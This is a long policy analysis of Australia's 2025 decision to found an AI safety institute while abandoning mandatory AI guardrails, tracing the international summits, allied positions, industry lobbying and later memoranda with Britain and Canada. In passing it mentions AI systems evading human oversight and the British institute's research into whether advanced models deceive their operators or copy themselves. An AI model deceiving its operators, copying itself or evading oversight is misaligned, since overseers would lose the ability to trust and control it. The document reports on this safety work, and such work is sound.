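By May 2026 the charity Good Ancestors had joined the Copyright and AI Reference Group, through which the government consults on copyright and AI. In late 2025 the government asked the group about licensing copyright material for AI, the legal status of what AI produces, and cheaper ways to enforce rights, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei*. The same briefing says that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was not a member.

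The charity was worried about catastrophic risk, but it also took up copyright. AI companies want to train models on books, music and journalism without negotiating with every owner, and the charity thought Australian copyright law was deterring them from training models in Australia. On 25 March 2026, a week before a visit by Anthropic's chief executive, it sent Charlton's office a two-page brief that it also planned to give to MPs, senators and journalists. The brief covered why AI companies wanted data centres in Australia and how the government might settle the copyright dispute. In the covering email, the charity admitted that its position was "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us", because it usually wanted more regulation but thought the companies had the stronger arguments here, provided that the government dealt with the main risks.

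In May the charity turned this into a draft scheme with two parts. Companies would get a permit giving them legal certainty to train models in Australia if they paid a fee, gave owners a workable way to opt out, and met the government's expectations of data centres. Separately, the government would pay Australian creators from a public fund, modelled on the payments authors receive for library loans. The charity kept the two parts separate so that ministers could set the payments without tying them to the fees, and so that the fund would not look like a licensing scheme.

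The charity sent the draft to the office on 15 May, ahead of a half-hour online meeting on 19 May. The next day the office introduced the charity to the adviser on copyright in the attorney-general's office. This access was quick and useful, but it was for a proposal that had nothing to do with the summits and little to do with safety.

In May, the office was perhaps interested partly because the charity's scheme would make life easier for AI companies and bring in investment, but their contact had begun ten months earlier with a discussion of safety. The charity also had to defend the scheme. By 1 June it was answering a media inquiry by explaining that the scheme was the opposite of a free exemption, and by pointing to its own record of calling for more regulation.

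### What OpenAI and Anthropic had

A count of meetings would be misleading because the releases cover different things. The emails with Good Ancestors come from Charlton's office, while those with OpenAI and Anthropic come mainly from the office of Ayres, the senior minister. According to its log of releases, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published extracts from Ayres's diary in response to a request about "technology industry heads", so the absence of advocates from the extracts is not evidence that he didn't meet any. The documents do show how senior the companies' contacts were and what they discussed.

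Ayres's diary for 5 June 2025, about three weeks after he took office, lists meetings with a Google senior vice-president and the leaders of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. On 25 November, the day the institute was announced, it lists a meeting between another Google vice-president and four members of the government, including the treasurer.

On 28 May 2025, OpenAI asked through a consultancy to meet Ayres. An email sent that day by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says that a visitor from the company would meet one of the department's senior officials the following week, and that OpenAI also had two hours with the Office of National Intelligence. Ayres met the company's chief economist for half an hour on 30 June. His briefing, later released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, suggested inviting OpenAI to talks alongside a government roundtable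 on productivity. The discussion points covered growth, data centres and public services, but not dangerous capabilities.

On 1 December 2025, the afternoon before publication, Ayres's office sent both companies the National AI Plan under embargo. Charlton's office had kept Good Ancestors informed about the institute but does not seem to have sent the charity a copy of the plan, though Ayres's office may have. The advance copies were mostly a courtesy, because it was too late for anyone to change the plan.

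Anthropic's access went further because the company was negotiating a memorandum of understanding with the government, covering safety, research, the economic effects of AI and data centres. On 6 February 2026 Charlton's chief of staff told the company that "we have accepted your changes with only two minor exceptions", according to emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Parties to an agreement expect to edit the text, so this is not evidence of unusual favour, but the Good Ancestors emails do not show the charity editing any government document. The Department of Finance records that Ayres signed the memorandum on 1 April. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a 20-minute appointment with Ayres, Charlton and the prime minister scheduled for that day.

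The companies did not get everything they asked for. Ayres missed OpenAI's launch party because he was travelling, and Charlton's office turned down a dinner with Anthropic. But both companies had far more to offer the government than a charity did. The briefing for the April meeting put Anthropic's investment at the top of what the government wanted.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also drafted an agenda for an hour-long technical discussion with Anthropic about safety, covering how the company tests models for misuse, monitors them after release and would report a crisis that threatened the public. Officials could learn things from Anthropic that no charity could tell them, but the company had a commercial interest in how the government used the information.

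The clearest case of a summit opening a door involves these companies. Charlton went to the India AI Impact Summit, the next in the series after Paris, in February 2026. On 18 February he was due to meet OpenAI at 2.30 pm in the company's lounge at the venue, and Amodei at 3 pm in a hotel. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Bilateral* (2026) lists what Australia wanted from the meeting with Amodei: major investments first, then electricity and copyright, and after those a commitment to work together on frontier AI safety. Charlton's office had considered announcing the memorandum in India, but his chief of staff agreed with Anthropic that it might get "lost in the noise of a big summit".

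## What weakened after the Paris summit?

By the time Good Ancestors began regular contact with Charlton's office in July 2025, the summits had stopped producing texts that the group could make much use of. At the Paris summit that February, governments made no new commitments on safety institutes or frontier AI, and the United States and Britain did not sign the statement. In March an American trade association complained to the US government about several Australian rules, including those planned for high-risk AI. In June the US government renamed its own safety institute and changed its purpose.

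### What Australia signed in Paris

Most of the Paris Statement is about spreading the benefits of AI. The signatories listed six priorities, including digital divides, the future of work and the environment. "Safe" appears in the list as one of seven adjectives for what AI should be.

A short paragraph near the end also covers safety. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which only records that the commitments exist. They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation, and to continue work on transparency.

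Nine months earlier in Seoul, ministers had described AI's potential to help with biological weapons and to evade human oversight as severe risks. The Paris Statement mentioned neither risk, nor AI safety institutes. Anyone who wanted to hold Australia to something specific had to go back to the older texts, which the Paris Statement did at least commend.

The signatories of the Paris statement agreed that harnessing AI for the economy and society "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". This is close to the Australian campaign's argument that people will not use AI they distrust, but the release for the campaign's open letter six weeks later did not quote it. The campaigners may not have noticed the sentence, or may not have wanted to draw attention to such a weak statement.

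The more concrete results in Paris concerned other subjects, such as a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use. The Australian Government joined a network of observatories on AI and work, and a statement on gender-based online harassment. Its industry department wrote that the Paris Statement "builds on the work" of Bletchley and Seoul, which overstates the connection, because little of their content survived.

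Australia sent two ministers to Bletchley but apparently only officials to Paris, including Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department. Canada sent its outgoing prime minister, Justin Trudeau. A minister or an official can agree to a non-binding statement, but journalists and senators are less likely to remind an official of it later.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

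The American government did not give its reasons for not signing the declaration, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. But its general attitude was clear from the speech by the vice president, JD Vance. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and wanted governments to put growth ahead of safety.

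In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many people attributed the refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. He also cited a report in The Times that the Americans had wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

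The final text refers repeatedly to the United Nations and to sustainability, so if The Times was right, the Americans failed to get two of their three demands. It does not mention existential risk, but the French hosts may have left it out without any pressure. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The United States can hardly have refused to sign because the text was too strict about safety.

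Britain said it objected to the text because it was too weak. A government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Americans. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet thought the refusal to sign could mean that Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. UKAI, a trade body, told the BBC it welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

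The official explanation is hard to accept in full. Britain had hosted or co-hosted two earlier summits whose texts were also vague about global governance, and it signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to say what the government disagreed with in the statement. Wanting to stay close to the new American administration was probably part of the reason, though there is no direct evidence of this.

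Taken at face value, Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign the summit statement supported doing more on safety, and Australian advocates could have used them to argue for that. But the simpler account was that Australia had signed the statement and its two closest partners in AI testing had declined to.

Eight of the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration also signed in Paris, so Australia was hardly isolated. Of the 27 countries that agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign, but a country may also be missing because its government sent nobody senior enough to sign or ran out of time.

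### What happened to the risk thresholds

Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to identify thresholds of severe risk and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Sixteen AI companies also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. In the UK Government's release at the end of the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that under these plans companies would decide when a model was too risky to release and governments when the risks became severe.

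Outside experts expected governments to take the work seriously, and gave those that wanted to develop proposals some material to start from. A month before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, made continued progress on safety commitments one of their three tests of success. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* recommended that governments agree on concrete next steps and suggested they learn from civil nuclear power and aviation.

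They do not seem to have produced any thresholds. The Paris signatories did not mention them, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, complained that the summit had ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That seems right about the thresholds, but it is slightly unfair about the companies' promises, because the signatories did note the voluntary commitments.

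The Australian industry department's account also suggests this. Australia took part in the summit's "Trust in AI" track, which focused on work begun at Bletchley and Seoul. The department named the Network, the international scientific report and the company commitments as part of this work, but not the thresholds. Governments may have discussed proposals in private, but if any government had published one, the experts asking for it would probably have said so.

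Other promises with the same deadline did better. Scientists finished the International AI Safety Report in time, although the organisers gave it only a side event. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* praised the new safety commitments of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and asked what had happened to the French company Mistral's. Campos and Touzet noted that the official programme included no follow-up from the companies. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the companies presented their frameworks in hotels around the city instead.

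The plan lapsed only partly because the US government had changed three weeks before the summit. France had already shifted the summit's focus to investment, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* concluded that the Trump administration agreed with President Macron's move away from rights and risks. The work was also technically hard. The Network's first joint test had just found that small differences in method could change the results, and governments cannot easily agree on a limit before they agree on how to measure it.

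Australia's missed deadline was better documented than its lack of an institute, but the advocates' campaign did not use the deadline in its releases. This was probably sensible, because every signatory had missed it and thresholds are much harder to explain to voters than an institute.

The lapse probably hurt the case for an Australian AI Act more than the case for an institute. If countries had agreed on thresholds, Australian officials could have copied an international definition of a dangerous model into a draft law instead of writing their own or borrowing one from the EU.

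### New Delhi

Australia also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the outcome of the next summit, which India hosted in February 2026. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text came out, so a few presumably joined later. The United States and Britain endorsed it, as did China, Russia and Iran.

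A text acceptable to all of these governments was unlikely to contain much on safety, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. In a passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests that anyone may use. In most other passages they only "take note" of a voluntary scheme.

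| Text | Wording on danger | AI safety institutes | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not named, but "public sector capability" | Both agreed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | "Broad range of risks" | Support for efforts to create or expand them | Both agreed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including evasion of human oversight | A plan to share methods through them | Both agreed |
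| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Not mentioned | Neither signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | Not mentioned | Both endorsed |

Advocates got nothing new to cite from the New Delhi summit. "Appropriate policy frameworks" could include a law, but the phrase does not require a government to pass one. A minister who wanted to avoid regulation could have quoted the line about voluntary measures.

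Fortune reported that many people had hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers shape AI and prevent a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits. It described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Australia had come partly for the investment, though Charlton also planned to meet his counterparts from the United States, Britain, Canada and India. His *Speech to AI Summit* began with the history of Australian sheep shearing and discussed the role of workers.

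He did bring back one safety agreement, separate from the declaration. Ayres and Charlton announced in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that he had signed a memorandum with Canada at the summit. A year earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised governments not to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because a mixed agenda would produce weak results. He wanted them to deal with security risks through smaller, dedicated channels, and the Canadian agreement is one example. But a technical agreement between two departments is less useful to advocates than a declaration by world leaders, because few people outside the departments will have heard of it.

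### When the allies agreed

Until early 2025, advocates could tell ministers that founding an institute would match what Australia's most important partners were doing. A Conservative government in Britain had started the summits, and a Democratic administration in the United States led the Network. An Australian minister who founded an institute in 2024 would have pleased both governments without having to choose between them.

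The agreement between the allies also gave people who wanted regulation some political protection. If American companies complained about an Australian law, the Australian government could in principle have pointed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which the United States had also accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier AI.

This became much harder in 2025. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said the administration was "troubled" by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws on US tech companies", according to the Law Gazette. In June, the US government remade its AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST, the standards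 agency that houses it.

The United States therefore still had a body that tests AI, and Australian advocates could truthfully say so, but it was no longer a good example of the sort of institute they wanted. In February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. In the same announcement, NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Advocates who cited the American centre as a model now had to explain why an Australian institute should be more concerned with safety than the American one was.

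The British change was smaller. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute early in 2025, but Greg Sadler wrote in The Strategist that its priorities had not significantly changed. The institute still studied how AI could help malicious people, and whether advanced systems could deceive their operators or copy themselves. Sadler had an interest in saying so, because he wanted Australia to found a similar institute, but other evidence supports him. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, calling loss of control of advanced AI potentially "catastrophic". Australia's ABC News later reported that the British institute was the first organisation outside the United States to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from public release as too dangerous.

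The EU was the obvious partner for advocates of an Australian AI Act to cite, but its position was becoming less certain. Per Capita's *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, pointed to signs that Europe was giving up some of its earlier principles. The EU had just dropped a planned directive to help consumers sue over harm from AI. Its main AI law remained in place, though, so advocates still had a major foreign example.

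### The trade complaint

In late February 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) asked the public to report unfair trade practices by other countries, so that it could recommend remedies to the president. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) submitted a list of foreign "digital trade barriers" that it said harmed American firms on 11 March, the deadline for comments. The association's members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X.

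AI was apparently one of the association's lesser complaints about Australia. Information Age's *Big tech wants Trump's help to weaken Australian laws* first described the association's objection to the News Media Bargaining Code, under which the government can make large technology companies help to pay for Australian journalism. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) also listed a proposed charge on platforms, which they could reduce by making deals with publishers. Sadler reported that the association also complained about the spread of AI laws, particularly Australia's proposed regulation of high-risk AI models.

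The complaint was short, but its timing made it more serious. The Trump administration was threatening tariffs from 2 April on countries with unfair trade barriers, and Australia was about to hold an election. Most of the frontier models that Australians use come from American companies, which would bear much of the cost of an Australian AI Act. Sadler noted that the Act under discussion would have brought Australia into line with the EU, whose strict approach American technology executives were already attacking.

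Opponents could now use the campaign's argument about allies against it. In 2024 a supporter of regulation could say that Australia would be acting alongside the United States. After March 2025 an opponent could reply that Australian exporters might lose access to the American market if Australia regulated, and a closer relationship with Washington would give a minister more to lose.

The submission is good evidence of what the companies wanted, but it does not prove that the complaint changed Australian policy. The American government did not have to take up every item on the trade association's list. The submission cannot show whether American officials ever raised the AI rules with Canberra, or whether ministers had the threat in mind when they later dropped the mandatory guardrails.

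The complaint was no argument against an Australian institute, because the Americans still had a testing body of their own.

### Who was left to work with?

Sadler argued that American deregulation made an Australian institute more necessary. The government announced one seven months later, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced the decision.

The memorandum with Britain is firmer evidence that Australia still had a partner on safety. Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed it in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The terms appear in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). It sets up a framework for cooperation between the two institutes, under which the governments aim to:

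- share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test AI systems
- carry out joint research, including on how to measure, test and manage risks
- support the work of the Network, which by then no longer had "safety" in its name

The overview gives no budget, deadline or number of staff, and the phrase "aim to" gives both governments wide discretion. The British and Australian governments also presented the agreement differently. The Australian overview omits the cyber attacks and staff exchanges that the UK Government mentioned. In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Charlton and Ayres spoke more generally about safe and responsible AI, and Charlton described the agreement as part of closer cooperation with democracies.

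The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) shows more clearly how such an agreement works in practice. Each side had 30 days to name the officials in charge, and both had 180 days to write a joint work plan. They may exchange staff, develop tests together and study technical safeguards for advanced AI, with each side paying its own costs. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either side can leave with six months' notice.

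It also does not authorise sharing classified information. This could be a serious limit, because governments are most likely to classify the most worrying test results, such as those on biological weapons. The two countries can make separate arrangements for exchanging information if they need to. The overview of the British memorandum does not mention classified material.

Both agreements followed from the Australian government's decision to found an institute, announced in November 2025, so they cannot explain that decision. Britain signed its agreement before the institute was fully open. The government had planned to establish it in early 2026, but on the day of the signing the department described it as "currently being established", and a few days later a spokesperson told ABC News that it would be "operational soon". Its first head, Kate Conroy, had started that month. Britain was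 evidently willing to work with an institute that had barely begun, which suggests that the political decision to create one mattered more than its technical strength.

The two memoranda do not support the case for an AI Act, because they cover testing and research and include no call for either government to regulate. They show that the alliance argument for an institute remained fairly strong after the American change. After March 2025, the United States was hostile to binding rules, and that was the closest thing to an allied position on them.

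### How much of the loss is certain?

The lack of new promises is the easiest loss to document, because anyone can compare the texts. How much harm it did is less clear, because the Seoul argument still worked well enough for Charlton to repeat it in November 2025. The loss probably mattered more once Australia had an institute, because advocates could no longer use that argument and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit had produced a new one for an AI Act.

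The list of Paris signatories, Vance's speech and the new instructions to the American institute also document the split between the allies. The split plausibly made the Australian government more cautious about regulation, since an ally that threatens tariffs is hard to ignore. But this is an inference, and ministers had other reasons to be cautious about an AI Act, including pressure at home for higher productivity. The American and British endorsements in New Delhi did not repair the split in a way that helped advocates, because the text committed countries to so little.

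The evidence of harm to the campaign is weakest for the loss of ministers who had signed in person. According to the Australian Government, Ed Husic left the industry portfolio two days before the campaign called an institute his personal promise. But Richard Marles, who had gone to Bletchley with him, was still deputy prime minister. Ayres and Charlton then accepted the supposed promise as the government's own, so the change of minister may have harmed the campaign very little.

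By May 2026 Australia again had a minister whose name was on international agreements about AI safety. Charlton had signed one with Britain in Canberra. According to his and Ayres's release, he had also signed one with Canada in New Delhi, but the published Canadian text lists officials as the signatories, including Helen Wilson for Australia. Advocates could ask him what the two work programmes had produced, but they could not use either document to ask him for a law.

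## Why did Canberra create an institute in 2025 but drop the mandatory guardrails?

On 25 November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute, one of the campaign's two requests. A week later it rejected the other, mandatory guardrails, by publishing a National AI Plan that relied on existing law instead. Most likely, ministers had decided against a general AI law and saw an institute as a cheap way to help existing regulators cope. They cited the summits to justify the institute, but the released documents do not show that the summits led them to create it.

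### What the guardrails would have required

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the government's proposal in September 2024 as *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Officials began by admitting that the "current regulatory system is not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. They wrote that Australia had rules on how companies develop gene and nuclear technology, but few for AI. They also noted broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm.

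The department proposed ten duties for organisations that develop high-risk AI or use it to provide a product or service. In outline, these organisations would have to:

- set up a process for accountability and publish it
- identify and reduce risks, and check the quality and origin of their data
- test systems before release and monitor them afterwards
- make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene
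- tell people when they are dealing with AI, and let those it affects challenge the result
- share information with other companies in the supply chain, keep records and certify that they comply

Whether a use was high-risk would depend on the harm it could do to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to particular groups, or to society as a whole. The duties would probably apply to software that screens job applicants, but they would not apply to software that plans parcel deliveries.

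For campaigners worried about catastrophic risk, the most important part concerned general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all of these models because nobody can foresee every use of them, though it asked whether some should have fewer requirements. The EU's law, by comparison, sets basic requirements for every general-purpose model and adds more only for those that pose "systemic risk".

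The department offered three legal routes. The government could write the guardrails into existing laws field by field, pass a framework law and amend existing laws to match, or create a new AI Act for the whole economy. The campaign wanted the Act, but all three routes would have made the guardrails binding.

Officials also used the summits to support the guardrails. They wrote that binding rules would bring Australia closer to the EU, Canada and Britain, which had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and that rules for the most advanced systems would build on the safety commitments companies made around the Seoul summit. They also drew on the interim version of the international scientific report that began at Bletchley to argue that AI needs a specific regulatory response. The department cited Bletchley to support a law in 2024 and an institute a year later, so the declaration does not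 explain why ministers chose one over the other.

Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said the government would legislate "as soon as we can", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. The consultation ran for a month from 5 September, and by 17 October the government had published 275 submissions, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). In January 2025 Husic was still saying the rules were in their final stages, but by May he was no longer the minister.

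### From "not fit for purpose" to "robust"

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) said that established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Each regulator would deal with AI in its own field, so the medicines regulator, for example, would continue to oversee AI in medical devices. The chapter on safety does not mention the guardrails or explain how laws that officials had found unfit for purpose fifteen months earlier had become "robust". On the day of the Plan's release, MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) stated the decision more clearly than the government had. *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reported that existing law would replace the guardrails.

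The two assessments are at least partly compatible. Existing law may cover much of the harm people suffer when a business uses AI badly, such as discrimination or misleading conduct, but still leave developers largely free to build and release models as they like. The department had identified this gap in 2024, and the Plan did not fill it. The Plan's specific legal measures, such as further restrictions on apps that make fake nude images and minor clarifications of consumer law, deal almost entirely with how people use AI.

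The government did leave open the option of more regulation. At the end of the safety chapter, it asked regulators to report gaps in the law to the new institute and said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more was needed.

Critics focused on the missing rules. The University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* said the government had "officially abandoned" the guardrails and was out of step with public opinion. Greens senator David Shoebridge complained of "glib assurances" about existing law, according to the Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) welcomed the Plan's ambitions on privacy and stronger regulators but called them aspirations, and said the government lacked the desire to regulate large technology companies before their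 systems hurt people. A milder response in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* accepted that overly restrictive rules could slow adoption, but asked for sustained investment in the institute.

Charlton gave the fullest public defence five months later in his speech *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, which MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) dates to early May. He said the government had considered a central AI authority and rejected it because it would duplicate the work of existing regulators. He argued that AI runs through every part of the economy, so every regulator has to treat it as part of its own job.

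Charlton makes a reasonable case against a single regulator, but the guardrails did not depend on one. Under the department's first option, existing regulators would have enforced the same ten duties through their own laws. His argument therefore does not explain why the government decided against the duties.

### The institute

Ayres and Charlton announced that the institute would assess what new AI systems can do, share information across government and advise "where updates to legislation might be needed". Under the Plan, the institute would study both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses an AI system.

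This is a wide remit for a small body, and it differs somewhat from what the campaign wanted. Alexander Saeri, a University of Queensland researcher whom Australians for AI Safety quoted on the day, said the institute should concentrate on frontier risks likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm. Independent MP Kate Chaney had asked for both kinds of work in a discussion paper that month. She wanted the institute to monitor risks, cooperate with other countries and support regulators without becoming a regulator itself, and the government agreed to all of this. It was less forthcoming about her request that the institute be independent and well resourced. Planning was well advanced when her paper came out, so the similarities probably come from a shared foreign model.

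Few people objected to the announcement. Microsoft, trade unions and academics all welcomed it, according to *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (Dudley-Nicholson, 2025).

### What the released submission shows

The strongest documentary evidence that the summits influenced the institute's creation is the ministerial submission that officials cleared on 24 November, the day before the announcement. The submission, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), told ministers that announcing the institute "will reaffirm Australia's commitment", as a signatory of all three summit texts, to work with its partners.

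This is fairly good evidence that officials used the signatures as a justification. They thought the summits were worth mentioning to ministers in a confidential document, not just in speeches, and they expected other governments to see the institute as consistent with what Australia had signed.

The submission cannot show that the signatures caused the decision. The government had already decided to create the institute, and officials were asking ministers to note a plan for setting it up. The sentence describes an effect the announcement would have, not a reason for making it. A government that had founded an institute for purely domestic reasons could have written the same sentence.

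The reasons may be in the redacted parts of the submission. Before releasing it, officials blacked out its first key point and a passage about the announcement, using exemptions that protect cabinet discussions and internal advice. These passages might show that ministers worried about breaking a promise made in Seoul, or that nobody mentioned it. A cabinet paper written before the decision and listing the Seoul Declaration among the reasons for an institute would be much better evidence, but Australian cabinet records normally stay closed for 20 years.

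The next visible point in the submission supports a different explanation, because officials presented the institute as part of the same policy that replaced the guardrails. They told ministers that the Plan would announce the government's position on regulation, with the institute as "a key element" of it.

Ayres also combined the two subjects in public. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* (Ayres, 2025), Lane reminded him of Husic's year of consultation and promise of mandatory rules. Ayres replied that he was building on that work, that the institute was an important part of the government's approach, and that Australia had "signed up" to an institute in Seoul. He was using the summit to answer a question about a law the government was about to drop. He almost certainly knew that the guardrails would not be in the Plan, which was about a week away.

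Press coverage tended to treat the institute as a promise kept, though reports differed on which promise. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) described the announcement as fulfilling a promise Labor made before the election.

### Other reasons to want an institute

An institute cost about A$7.5 million a year, a tiny item in the federal budget, and imposed no costs on business. But it would have been cheap in 2024 too, as Senator David Pocock had noticed at the Senate inquiry. The low cost explains why ministers could easily agree to it, but not why they did so in November 2025.

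The timing makes more sense if the institute was meant to soften the loss of the guardrails. Ministers announced it a week early and got several days of favourable coverage before they published a Plan that they must have known would disappoint people. Ayres told the ABC that he wanted to use the week to "sketch out" what the institute would do. If that was the aim, it only partly worked, because it did little to appease the Plan's critics.

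A less cynical version of this explanation is that the government needed the institute because it had rejected a central regulator. In his May speech Charlton said that existing regulators would need clear responsibilities and technical help, "and so that's why we set up the AI Safety Institute". A regulator of banks or medicines cannot easily judge what a frontier model can do, and it would be wasteful for each regulator to hire its own specialists. This is the most specific reason a minister has given, and it does not involve the summits. But Charlton gave it afterwards, while defending the policy, and in November he had told reporters that the institute fulfilled a commitment made in Seoul.

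Public concern about AI was high. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton cited a survey of 47 countries in which only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. He also cited a 2025 figure that 78% worried about bad outcomes. This concern gave ministers a reason to act, but it does little to explain why they created an institute and dropped the guardrails. The public also wanted stronger regulation, so a government that was simply following opinion would have kept them.

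The minister had also changed. Husic had brought the guardrails close to legislation but never announced an institute. Ayres replaced him and within seven months had announced an institute and dropped the guardrails. The change of minister could explain both decisions, since a new minister can abandon a predecessor's policy more easily than his own. But it isn't evidence of Ayres's actual reasons, and he served under the same prime minister as Husic.

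Foreign support for binding rules had also weakened, which made the guardrails harder to justify but did not affect the case for an institute. The department had drawn on the EU's law and a Canadian bill when it designed the guardrails, and had cited Britain's plans for a bill. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and Britain had not introduced its own by the end of the year. The United States was openly hostile to foreign regulation of its technology companies, and the Plan records that Australia had agreed to develop a technology deal with Washington that would cover AI.

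Together, the domestic explanations account for most of what happened, but they are least convincing on the form the new body took. A government that only wanted to coordinate its regulators could have created an AI unit with another name and no role abroad. Canberra instead copied a type of institution that Britain invented for the Bletchley summit and that the Network later gave a common set of tasks. The summits may well have influenced the form of the institute more than the decision to create one.

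### The same signatures, two results

Accountability politics, the tactic of holding a government to its public commitments, depends on four conditions. The institute met most of them better than the guardrails did.

| Condition | AI safety institute | Mandatory guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise that campaigners can quote | Weak wording in the Seoul Declaration, but short and easy to quote | Clear statements by Husic and the department in 2024; some support in the Seoul Ministerial Statement |
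| A visible gap between promise and action | Australia had no institute | The government could point to existing laws |
| An audience that ministers care about | Partners in the Network, crossbenchers and business groups, all broadly in favour | Voters and the Greens in favour; American companies and the US government against |
| A feasible remedy | About A$7.5 million a year and no new law | New legislation, with costs for companies that develop or use AI |

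The first row is surprising because the government had promised the guardrails more clearly than it had ever promised an institute. A minister had said the government would legislate, and the department had explained at length why existing law was inadequate, so campaigners could point to the promise without having to interpret a diplomatic text. Ministers still dropped the guardrails and created the institute, so the strength of a promise cannot have mattered very much on its own.

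The guardrails were difficult because they would have imposed duties on companies, including powerful American ones, when the government wanted investment and higher productivity. Parliament was probably not the obstacle, since Labor and the Greens together had a Senate majority after the 2025 election, and the Greens had told the campaign that they supported an AI Act.

Australia's summit signatures may give advocates leverage only when their request is easy to grant. Alternatively, the signatures may have had no effect, and ministers chose the cheaper and less controversial request. Both explanations fit the outcome, and two decisions by one government are not enough to tell which is right.

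### A branch, not an agency

In February 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton that the institute would be a branch of its Technology and Digital Policy Division. It would have four teams. The first would watch for new risks, and the second would test advanced models. The third would advise agencies and regulators and deal with the intelligence community. The fourth would manage requests from regulators and track whether they had acted on the risks in their fields.

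The institute "has no statutory powers", the department wrote, and is not a compliance or enforcement body. If its staff find that a model can help someone attack a power grid, they can warn the responsible agency. That agency can act only if an existing law allows it to. Otherwise, the institute has to persuade ministers to change the law.

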